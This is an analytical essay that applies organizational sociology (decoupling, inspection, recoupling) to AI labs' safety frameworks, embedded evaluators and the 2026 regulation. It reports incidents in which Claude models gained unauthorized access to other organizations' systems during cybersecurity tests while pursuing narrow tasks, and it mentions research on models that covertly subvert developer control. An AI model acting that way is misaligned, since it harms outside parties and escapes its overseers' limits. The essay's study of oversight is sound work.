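The best support for Frimpong comes from a safety procedure that itself caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet. The models were told that they were in a simulation, and they ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic had therefore given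 a vendor part of its control while measuring how dangerous the models were. But a lab would have less control over its models if it never measured their hacking skills, so one partner's error is a poor reason to stop testing.

### What imperfect procedures are good for

People can learn to improve a procedure by carrying it out, even before it works. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) describes itself as practice for obligations that the company's framework might later impose. Anthropic published it in October 2025 with an internal review and one from METR. In early 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic responded with a revised version within about three weeks, and METR reviewed that too.

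It is less clear that this practice has produced sound arguments, because METR still found the August report far from adequate a year later. But Anthropic had become willing to report worse news. The pilot put the risk at "very low", while the August report raised it to "low" and disclosed mistakes that outsiders would probably not have discovered. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed so much that it could have kept quiet, some of it alarming.

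Other labs could learn from the same documents. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their competitors' risk reports for ideas about alignment training and monitoring, but she says the reports seldom contain enough practical detail to be as helpful as they could be.

The case for keeping records is stronger. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts of tests, and disclosed them on July 30, 2026. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

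This was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. But the records were useful only once somebody had a reason to look at them, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months. Mowshowitz points out that the company didn't notice its models' access to the internet until OpenAI's troubles prompted a review, and he doubts its assurance that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model.

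Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Describing them had evidently not been enough to correct them, but it probably made the diagnosis easier. Anthropic changed some of its practices within a month of disclosing the incidents.

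## Good faith and the avoidance of inspection

Anthropic found its fourth security incident only because staff were gathering records for METR to examine. Inviting outside inspection can reveal unwelcome facts, and Meyer and Rowan thought many organizations would avoid inspection for that reason. Their last two propositions explain how. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to do the opposite by inviting outside evaluators to work inside their companies.

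### The logic of confidence

An organization whose work departs from its formal structure needs another way to keep people cooperating. Meyer and Rowan say it relies on the logic of confidence and good faith, in which people assume that things are as they seem and that everyone is doing their job properly. A head teacher assumes that a certified teacher is teaching, and parents assume the head would know if the teacher weren't.

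Meyer and Rowan, drawing on the sociologist Erving Goffman, name three habits that protect the assumption of good faith: avoidance, discretion and overlooking. In a school, for example, the head teacher doesn't drop in on lessons, doesn't repeat gossip about a bad lesson, and treats strange exam results as a fluke.

According to Proposition 5, the more an organization takes its structure from shared beliefs about what is proper, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith to its members and to outsiders. These displays need not be fraudulent, and Meyer and Rowan suggest they may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules fit the work badly.

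Proposition 6 is that such organizations try to minimize inspection and evaluation by their own managers or by outsiders. An inspector may discover that the structure doesn't govern the work. Inspection also lowers morale even when it finds nothing, because it implies that people might not be acting competently and in good faith. Meyer and Rowan observed that the US federal government usually evaluated social programmes it only partly controlled and didn't evaluate its own. They thought it did so partly to undercut the state, local and private authorities that had been running such services.

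An organization that can't avoid inspection may make it ceremonial, arranging it so that it is unlikely to reveal whether a structure works. For example, a school inspector might count teaching certificates but never watch a lesson.

Outsiders often help organizations avoid inspection. Meyer and Rowan write that accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies accept credentials and vague goals at face value because this is more stable and certain than relying on inspection. An investor in an AI lab might likewise be content to know that a safety framework exists. Checking whether the lab follows it would take rare expertise and might produce an answer the investor doesn't want.

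The labs fit Proposition 5 only partly. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it invited outside testers partly to "foster trust" in the depth of its evaluations and safeguards, and partly to protect against its own blind spots. But the labs have also published a good deal that expresses neither the confidence nor the satisfaction that Proposition 5 predicts, such as the August report in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its own models.

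### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company is using a model internally. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and an evaluator who sees only the model can't assess those.

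Evaluators got more access in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In September, Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

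On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace in its offices. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's risk assessment team, so they depend less than most outsiders on the company to tell them where to look.

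Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own results and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The company also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

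The arrangement's weakest point is that Anthropic can end it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written a month before the announcement, the critic SE Gyges argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The comparison with banking is misleading here, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after an unwelcome report.

The redaction terms were seriously tested within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, since publishing a faster way to build powerful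 models could increase the danger METR was there to assess, but it would also be convenient for a company that wanted to keep its advantage.

METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one.

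### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, but the programme the company announced on November 16 was narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
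| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |

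Transluce has published the most detailed terms. Its staff may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They may also examine selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also had to approve each member of the team, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs.

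Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more troubling because Apollo Research and others say some of the worst risks lie in unreleased models. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

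*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about what Apollo Research can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps office rumours out of a public report, but an engineer may hesitate to speak if the company will then hear the allegation.

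OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before they become public. Computer security researchers commonly allow this because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that managers ignored a warning.

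Two of the four pilots have published end dates, and OpenAI has to agree to anything that follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI could therefore decline to renew its arrangement with an assessor it disliked, without having to expel it.

Critics quickly compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

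OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

### Do these arrangements contradict Proposition 6?

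On one reading they clearly do, since an organization trying to minimize inspection would not give outsiders company laptops. Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, still emphasizes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. Inspection has also already caused problems for AI companies. According to NPR, METR's November assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people responded by calling for new regulation. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

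On the other reading, the companies have accepted inspection partly on their own terms, since they chose the inspectors and can keep evidence from the public. Gyges regards the whole idea as suspect and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also states on its website that companies it has assessed have given it access to models and usage credits for its research.

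These ties are a reason for caution, but they haven't prevented METR from publishing conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and most of those who can will know someone at a lab. Friendships are harder to regulate than financial ties, which Anthropic already rules out.

The timing suggests that both readings could be partly right. Both companies made their promises after the Hugging Face attack had shaken confidence in the industry. Meyer and Rowan wrote that evaluation both accompanies and produces illegitimacy, so they might have expected inspectors to arrive once the assumption of good faith broke down. Proposition 6 may describe organizations with secure legitimacy, which AI labs did not have in September 2026.

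But a defender of the theory could use this argument to explain away almost any behaviour by a lab. A lab that refuses inspectors would be avoiding inspection, and a lab that admits them would be making inspection ceremonial. A fair test has to specify what real inspection would look like and then compare it with the terms on which a lab admits inspectors.

### Real and ceremonial inspection

Several researchers proposed standards before OpenAI announced its programme. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising serious concerns. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of OpenAI's future assessors warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lack sufficient access or resources, or if their findings have little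 influence on decisions. The following comparison draws on these proposals and Meyer and Rowan's account.

| Feature of real inspection | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors choose what to examine | Largely, given how much they can see | Only within agreed subjects |
| They see everyday work and talk freely to staff | Access close to that of an internal team | Limited access to staff, and no Slack |
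| They can publish bad news | Yes, Anthropic has no veto | Yes, but Transluce can't report on internal-only models |
| Readers can check the evidence | Mostly not, in the November assessment | No reports yet |
| The company can't choose or remove them | No | No |
| Inspection continues | Promised as "ongoing" | Pilots, two of them with fixed end dates |
| Findings reach someone who can overrule management | No special route announced, though METR can go to the public | Transluce's full report goes to a committee that can halt a release |

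Anthropic's arrangement is closer to real inspection on most rows of the table. OpenAI's has one advantage, which is that Transluce's unredacted findings will reach a committee with formal power over management, but this depends on the committee being willing to use that power. Goodfire's role is hard to place in the table because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work, which can be valuable without being inspection.

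Both programmes are more than ceremonial. An inspector who reads a model's unedited reasoning and training records is much closer to examining the work itself than to checking formal credentials. The companies have kept the most control over what the public learns and whether the inspectors come back.

A failure of inspection might not be the company's doing. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because labs rarely make structured claims about safety that an outsider could prove or disprove. Evaluators of AI models also lack agreed rules like the ones financial auditors use to decide what counts as revenue. She would rather see evidence made public than have everyone rely on experts' opaque judgement. The November assessment shows that present arrangements are far from meeting that standard. In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging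 Face, makes the related point that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is partly an answer to Cotra. It will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single clear counterexample would refute that claim, but proving it will be much harder because a model that is good at subversion may leave few signs of it.

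The terms also haven't been tested in the cases where they would harm a lab most. METR has criticized Anthropic's reasoning but has so far agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models it reviewed was low. Publishing the opposite conclusion just before an important release would strain the relationship far more. At OpenAI, the first useful evidence may be the account Transluce has promised to publish of which access requests the company refused.

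### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees can tell outsiders about a lab's practice without any formal arrangement, and Proposition 6 covers this kind of scrutiny too. OpenAI says it dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October 2026 for sharing confidential information, not for their opinions.

Confidentiality is reasonable as a general rule. A lab holds information that could help rivals or attackers, and it can't let employees decide which secrets to disclose whenever they believe safety is at stake. Embedded assessment also depends on confidentiality, since no company would open its records to assessors who might pass them on.

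The dismissals could still make inspection less effective if engineers decide that talking to an assessor isn't worth the risk, even when the company permits it. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff exactly what they may say to assessors.

The dismissals themselves would fit Proposition 6, as a way of avoiding scrutiny, if OpenAI punished leaks about safety more harshly than leaks about, say, a forthcoming product. If it treated all serious leaks alike, the dismissals would show only that the company enforces its confidentiality rules.

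David Robinson, who was not one of the three researchers, resigned from OpenAI and explained his decision in an essay in *The Atlantic* the same month. His reasons for leaving can't settle whether the researchers' dismissal was fair, and OpenAI can fairly object that one person's account doesn't establish how a whole company works.

Essays like his are useful because former employees can choose their subject, while an assessor has to agree on it with the company. But former employees still owe the company confidentiality, and they know only the part of it where they worked. An assessor inside OpenAI could investigate the same concerns with access to records. Under Apollo Research's terms, even the company's refusal to confirm what its staff had said could become public.

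## How structures adopted for appearance can become binding

A policy that an organization adopted mainly to look respectable can later govern its work. Sociologists call this process recoupling. Meyer and Rowan focused on why a gap between structure and practice can last, but later researchers have observed such gaps closing. Sometimes the organization hires people who believe in the policy, or a new leader starts to enforce it. Outsiders can also hold an organization to what it has said.

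### Staff who take the policy seriously

In a 1992 study of how American employers responded to civil rights law, the sociologist Lauren Edelman found that offices created largely as symbols eventually changed what employers did. An employer may want an equal opportunity officer only for show, but few people want to spend a career that way, and the people hired to run these offices tried to do the job in their title. They worked out what compliance would mean in their organization, wrote more detailed rules and pressed colleagues to follow them.

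András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a case study of this process in a government agency in a post-communist country. Outside pressure had forced the agency to adopt a formal procedure that conflicted with the ideology of its most powerful officials, who kept working in their old way. But to appear compliant, they had to bring in people who could operate the new procedure, and these people tended to believe in it. As the newcomers grew in number and influence, the procedure began to govern the agency's decisions, undermining the decoupling that the officials had brought them in to maintain.

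One agency is not enough to establish how often this happens. Researchers would be much less interested in an organization where the newcomers gave up and left, so published cases may make recoupling seem more common than it is. The mechanism can also fail at any of several steps. The organization has to need real specialists to keep up appearances, and those specialists have to believe in the policy and stay long enough to gain power.

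AI labs easily meet the first two conditions. A lab can't write a convincing report on a model's ability to help with biological weapons without hiring people who understand the danger, and such people often join because they worry about it. Labs meet the last condition less reliably, as the departures and reorganizations at OpenAI suggest. But OpenAI also promoted its head of alignment in July 2026, which is the kind of change that mattered in the agency Tilcsik studied.

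### Leaders who start to enforce the rules

Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) is the best-known study of recoupling from above. Hallett spent two years observing an urban American elementary school. The school had accepted accountability as an ideal but had left teachers largely free to run their classrooms as they liked. A new principal then took the ideal literally and began to monitor their work closely.

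When practice moved closer to policy, the teachers called the result "turmoil". They had lost the routines by which they knew what to expect and what counted as doing the job well, and many of them turned against the principal. *Inhabited institutionalism* (Carrigan, 2020) describes how interactions between teachers and administrators gave a seemingly rational policy an irrational meaning. The old gap between policy and practice had evidently been useful to the staff.

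A lab that suddenly enforced a neglected safety rule might have similar trouble. If engineers have always treated a two-week testing period as a target, a manager who holds back a launch on day thirteen will seem to be changing the rules, even though the written rule is the same. AI researchers can also change employers more easily than most teachers. Complaints and resignations after a crackdown would therefore be poor evidence that the rule was bad, and might instead show that the lab had begun to follow it.

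Leaders also sometimes recouple practice to policy only while they are being observed. In a co-authored study of how school principals carry out state-required teacher evaluations, Duncan found that principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show", giving a lesson that matched the district's policy during the formal evaluation but teaching differently day to day. The principals did this to spare teachers stress, not to deceive the state for its own sake. An assessor who visits a lab for six weeks could likewise see practices that follow policy only during the visit, which is a reason to examine old records as well as current work.

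### Outsiders who hold an organization to its words

Critics can quote an organization's public promises back to it. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the social and environmental risks of the large projects they finance. They describe how commitments that began mostly as talk became embedded in the banks. A bank that has publicly called itself responsible is embarrassed to tell a campaign group that it didn't mean it, and each concession makes the next harder to refuse.

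Measurement by outsiders can have an even stronger effect. Sauder and Espeland (2009) found that American law schools at first thought they could satisfy published rankings superficially while protecting their real work. Over time, people inside the schools came to think in terms of the rankings and policed one another's contribution to them. The schools' work was thus recoupled to the rankings, which can be a poor guide to the quality of legal education. A widely read safety index could likewise change what AI labs do, though it might only make them better at whatever the index measures.

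Structures adopted for appearance don't always become binding over time. MacLean and Behnam (2010) studied a company whose compliance programme had little connection to how it actually sold its products. The programme made the company look legitimate to staff and outsiders, while bad sales practices spread until they were too common to hide. The company then lost the legitimacy the programme had given it. The outcome probably depends largely on whether anyone in the organization has both the job of noticing violations and the power to act on them.

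### Which diversity programmes worked

The best quantitative evidence on that point comes from corporate diversity policies. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (2006), studied 708 private-sector workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002. They asked employers which programmes they had adopted and when, then matched the answers to the reports employers must file with the federal government on the race and sex of their workforce. This let them compare the make-up of each workplace's management before and after it adopted a programme.

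The programmes took three approaches. Some made particular people responsible for diversity, through a committee, full-time staff or a plan with goals. Others tried to reduce managers' bias through training and feedback. The rest used mentoring and networking to make women and minority workers less isolated.

Assigning responsibility led to the broadest gains. After a workplace created a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19 percent. The odds rose by 27 percent for black women and 12 percent for black men. Full-time diversity staff brought gains of 11 to 14 percent for the same groups. Diversity training had no measurable effect on the odds for women, and the odds for black men fell by about 7 percent after employers introduced it. Mentoring helped black women considerably but did less for the other groups.

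These are changes in odds, so the absolute effects were smaller than they sound. If black women held 2 percent of a company's management jobs, a 27 percent rise in their odds would bring them to about 2.5 percent.

Training, mentoring and networking also worked better in companies that had made someone responsible for results. A training course may tell managers what the company wants, but they return to their other targets once it ends, whereas a committee that has to explain the figures every year will keep asking why they haven't changed.

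The method can't fully separate the committee's effect from the effect of whatever led the company to create it. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes lasting differences, such as a location where it is easier to recruit women. But if a company appoints a committee in the same year that a new chief executive decides to promote more women, some of the effect of that decision would be attributed to the committee. If a sincere new interest in diversity explained the gains, it would be harder to explain why companies with the same interest so often chose training and gained nothing from it. Perhaps the least committed companies preferred training because it was easy.

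### What a study of AI labs would compare

An equivalent study would group safety structures by how they assign responsibility. One group would contain structures that make a person or small committee answerable for a result, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Another would contain principles, courses and statements of values, which encourage all employees to care about safety but make none of them responsible for it. A third would contain outside evaluators. Kalev and colleagues' results suggest that the first group would work best and would make the others more effective. Smith and colleagues found that product managers did less when they thought somebody else was responsible, which suggests the same.

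Finding something to measure would be harder. Employers had to report the composition of their workforce every year in a standard form, even when the figures were unflattering. No similar series exists for AI safety. A researcher with access to several labs could record how many required tests each had finished before a release, or how long staff took to respond to a monitoring alert. These figures would reveal policy–practice decoupling. To detect means–ends decoupling, the researcher would need a measure of results, such as the number of serious weaknesses outsiders found in each model after its release.

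Because there are so few labs, the study would have to compare releases instead of companies. A lab that released six models a year would supply thirty cases in five years, but those cases would share the same managers, culture and luck. Reorganizations allow before-and-after comparisons, but they usually happen during other upheavals. OpenAI's largest reorganization, for example, came in the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

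### California's Senate Bill 53

Most of the labs adopted their frameworks before any law required one, and later laws give outsiders a new way to hold labs to them. California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's thresholds for such a risk are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

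The framework has to describe how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, reduces risks, secures its model weights, uses outside evaluators and makes sure its staff carry out the framework. The company must review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It also has to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

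California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, and the state doesn't have to prove that a model was dangerous. The law therefore penalizes policy–practice decoupling but does little about means–ends decoupling, since a company that faithfully carries out a useless test has complied.

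The fine's small size limits its deterrent effect. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in almost $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be less than a day's revenue. A larger lab could earn that much in minutes. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity and could force a lab to hand over internal records. For a company that depends on investors' trust, the publicity and disclosure might do more harm than the fine.

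### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet these duties, including by writing a safety framework and giving regulators a report on each model. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

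According to CSIS, the European rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any of the American state laws. For example, they cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the state laws omit.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which is hard to treat as a routine expense. The power to evaluate a model may be even more important, because the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's account of its own safety work.

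### Enforcement so far

Neither law appears to have produced a fine against an AI lab by early December 2026. That isn't very surprising, since the Californian law had been in force for eleven months and the Commission's powers for four. The absence of fines could mean that the labs were complying, that officials were still investigating or that nobody was checking closely.

An early case under the California law might resemble the dispute over whether OpenAI skipped required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company released in the second month the law was in effect. If the Preparedness Framework counted as OpenAI's framework under the law and the critics read it correctly, the release was a violation. A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised, which the company has until now decided for itself.

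The state laws may not last long enough to settle such questions. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that the White House wants a national law that would override them.

The history of employment law suggests that labs' safety practices could outlast enforcement. Kelly and Dobbin explain in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* that federal officials actively enforced antidiscrimination law in the 1970s, but the law was vague about what employers had to do, so employers hired specialists to design programmes. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, these specialists defended the programmes on new grounds, arguing that a diverse workforce was good for business. A few years of serious enforcement could similarly leave AI labs with compliance staff who would resist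 dropping safety practices. But the employers' programmes survived partly because their purpose changed, and safety programmes might likewise survive as a way to reassure corporate customers, with less attention to preventing catastrophes.

### When the law copies the company

Edelman also saw a problem in this history, which she called legal endogeneity. Lawmakers pass a vague law, and organizations respond by creating structures that look like compliance, such as a written policy and a grievance procedure. As these structures become common, people come to see them as what a responsible employer does. Judges come to share this view and treat the structures as evidence that the employer obeyed the law. The organizations that the law was supposed to govern thus help decide what it means.

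Edelman and her colleagues tested this argument in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases. They distinguished between judges who mentioned a company's structures, judges who treated them as relevant, and judges who deferred to them without asking whether they worked. Deference became more common over time, and was most likely when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal question depended on something judges couldn't observe directly.

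The Supreme Court built part of this reasoning into law in 1998. In some cases of sexual harassment by a supervisor, an employer can now defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. The defence gives employers a reason to create a complaints procedure, which is sensible to require, but a court may accept a procedure that employees avoid because they have seen colleagues treated badly for using it.

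AI law is unusually exposed to this problem because legislators started from the companies' own structures. CSIS notes that Anthropic recommended its proposed transparency rules to legislators. The dangers of an unreleased model are also very hard for a judge to observe. A judge who can't tell whether a model's safeguards work may rely instead on the fact that the company has a framework, a safety committee and a 186-page report.

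Yet courts aren't necessarily wrong to give weight to a company's structures. Plitmann's *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard* reviews Edelman's work alongside the study by Kalev and colleagues, which found that some of the structures employers invented did put more women and black people into management. Legal endogeneity does harm when courts defer to structures without distinguishing a committee that changes promotions from a training course that doesn't.

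### Will labs keep the rule or rewrite it?

Suppose a lab's framework commits it to testing every new model for at least fourteen days before release. If the policy is purely voluntary, a manager who wants to launch after nine days has to overcome the safety staff's objections. Under the Californian law, the safety staff can add that the launch would be illegal, and the company's lawyers will probably agree. Even a small fine could change the outcome by strengthening the safety staff's position. Staff who believe in the policy, leaders who fear a lawsuit and outsiders who can read the framework would all push for the full fourteen days.

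The same lawyers will also read the next draft, and may suggest "We will test every new model for an appropriate period", which would be much harder to breach. The attorney general could prove from two dates that a test lasted nine days, but proving that nine days was inappropriate would take expert witnesses, and the court might well defer to the company's own process for deciding how long to test. A vaguer framework therefore makes violations harder to prove and legal endogeneity more likely. SaferAI had already found many of the companies' commitments vague in 2025, and Anthropic's separate compliance framework for California is much thinner than its main policy.

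The law puts some limits on this retreat, though each has a weakness.

| What the law requires | How it could tighten practice | How a lab could blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Following its own framework | Makes a broken promise punishable | Promise less |
| Justifying material changes | Shows critics when a rule has weakened | Give a general reason, such as new evidence |
| Describing its use of outside evaluators | Makes it awkward to have none | Use them for narrow questions |
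| Reporting critical incidents | Creates a record to compare with the framework | Read the definition of an incident narrowly |

Vagueness is also risky for the company. If it promises "appropriate" testing and a model then causes a disaster, a court will decide with hindsight what was appropriate. A cautious lawyer might prefer a precise promise that is easy to keep, such as holding a review meeting before each release or publishing a report every six months. The company could prove compliance by showing that these happened on schedule. If many labs reason this way, they will fill their frameworks with exact commitments to procedures, which they will reliably carry out whether or not the procedures make models safer. This would reduce policy–practice decoupling but increase means–ends decoupling.

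Independent audits could counter both kinds of retreat, since an auditor can check whether a procedure works, not only whether it was carried out. Legislators have struggled to pass audit requirements. CSIS reports that California's bill gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it in the final text, which only requires companies to disclose whether they use such evaluators. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition, but Illinois approved a bill in 2026 that requires outside audits.

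An auditor can fall into the same habit as a judge, especially if the lab pays for the audit and the law doesn't say what to look for. Early cases and audits will set expectations for later ones, so the questions officials ask first could matter more than the size of the first fine. Investigators will learn how a lab decided whether to launch by asking for the test results, the dates and the managers' messages about the decision, rather than for the testing policy, which the lab wrote to show to investigators.

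## How much a safety structure tells an outsider about practice

An attorney general who investigates an AI lab can demand test dates and managers' messages. Most other outsiders have to start from what the lab displays, such as a safety framework, a safety officer or a board committee. The theories of isomorphism and decoupling imply that they can't learn much this way. The argument has three premises:

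1. Pressures common to the whole field lead careful and careless labs alike to adopt the structure.
2. A lab can adopt the structure without changing its practice.
3. Outsiders see the structure and little of the practice.

The presence of the structure is therefore weak evidence about practice. This conclusion holds only if careful and careless labs adopt the structure at nearly the same rate. The argument doesn't strictly need the third premise, but that premise explains why anyone would rely on the structure.

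People often treat a formal structure as evidence of good practice. Edelman and colleagues found judges doing this in employment discrimination cases, and a later study, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, since a company with a grievance procedure may also treat its staff fairly, but a judge who never asked whether the procedure worked couldn't know whether they did.

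### Do careless labs adopt the same structures as careful ones?

Meyer and Rowan's example of a No Smoking sign suggests that careless organizations adopt safety structures as readily as careful ones, since both have as much reason to avoid charges of negligence. Large AI developers in California now have an even simpler reason to publish a safety framework, because the law requires one.

However, most labs published their frameworks before any law required it, and a voluntary choice can reveal something about the company. The best evidence for this comes from environmental regulation. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that agreed to monitor themselves and report their own violations. On average, facilities that committed to this later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic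 pollution. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) also found that companies in the programme improved their compliance and environmental performance.

Toffel and Short's explanation for this result suggests that it won't carry over to most safety frameworks. They argue that a signal separates good companies from bad ones only if it is too burdensome for the bad ones to fake. Reporting your own violations to a regulator is burdensome. Adopting a code of conduct or joining most voluntary environmental programmes takes almost no effort, partly because regulators make the programmes easy to join to attract members. A safety framework can be just as easy to adopt, as xAI showed when it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders.

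Signing a voluntary commitment can reveal little about a company's practice, as the commitments that AI companies made to the White House show. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had signed the same commitments, yet their scores varied widely. The date of signing was more informative. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The pattern had exceptions, since Inflection signed in July and scored 37 percent, while IBM signed in September and scored 53 percent.

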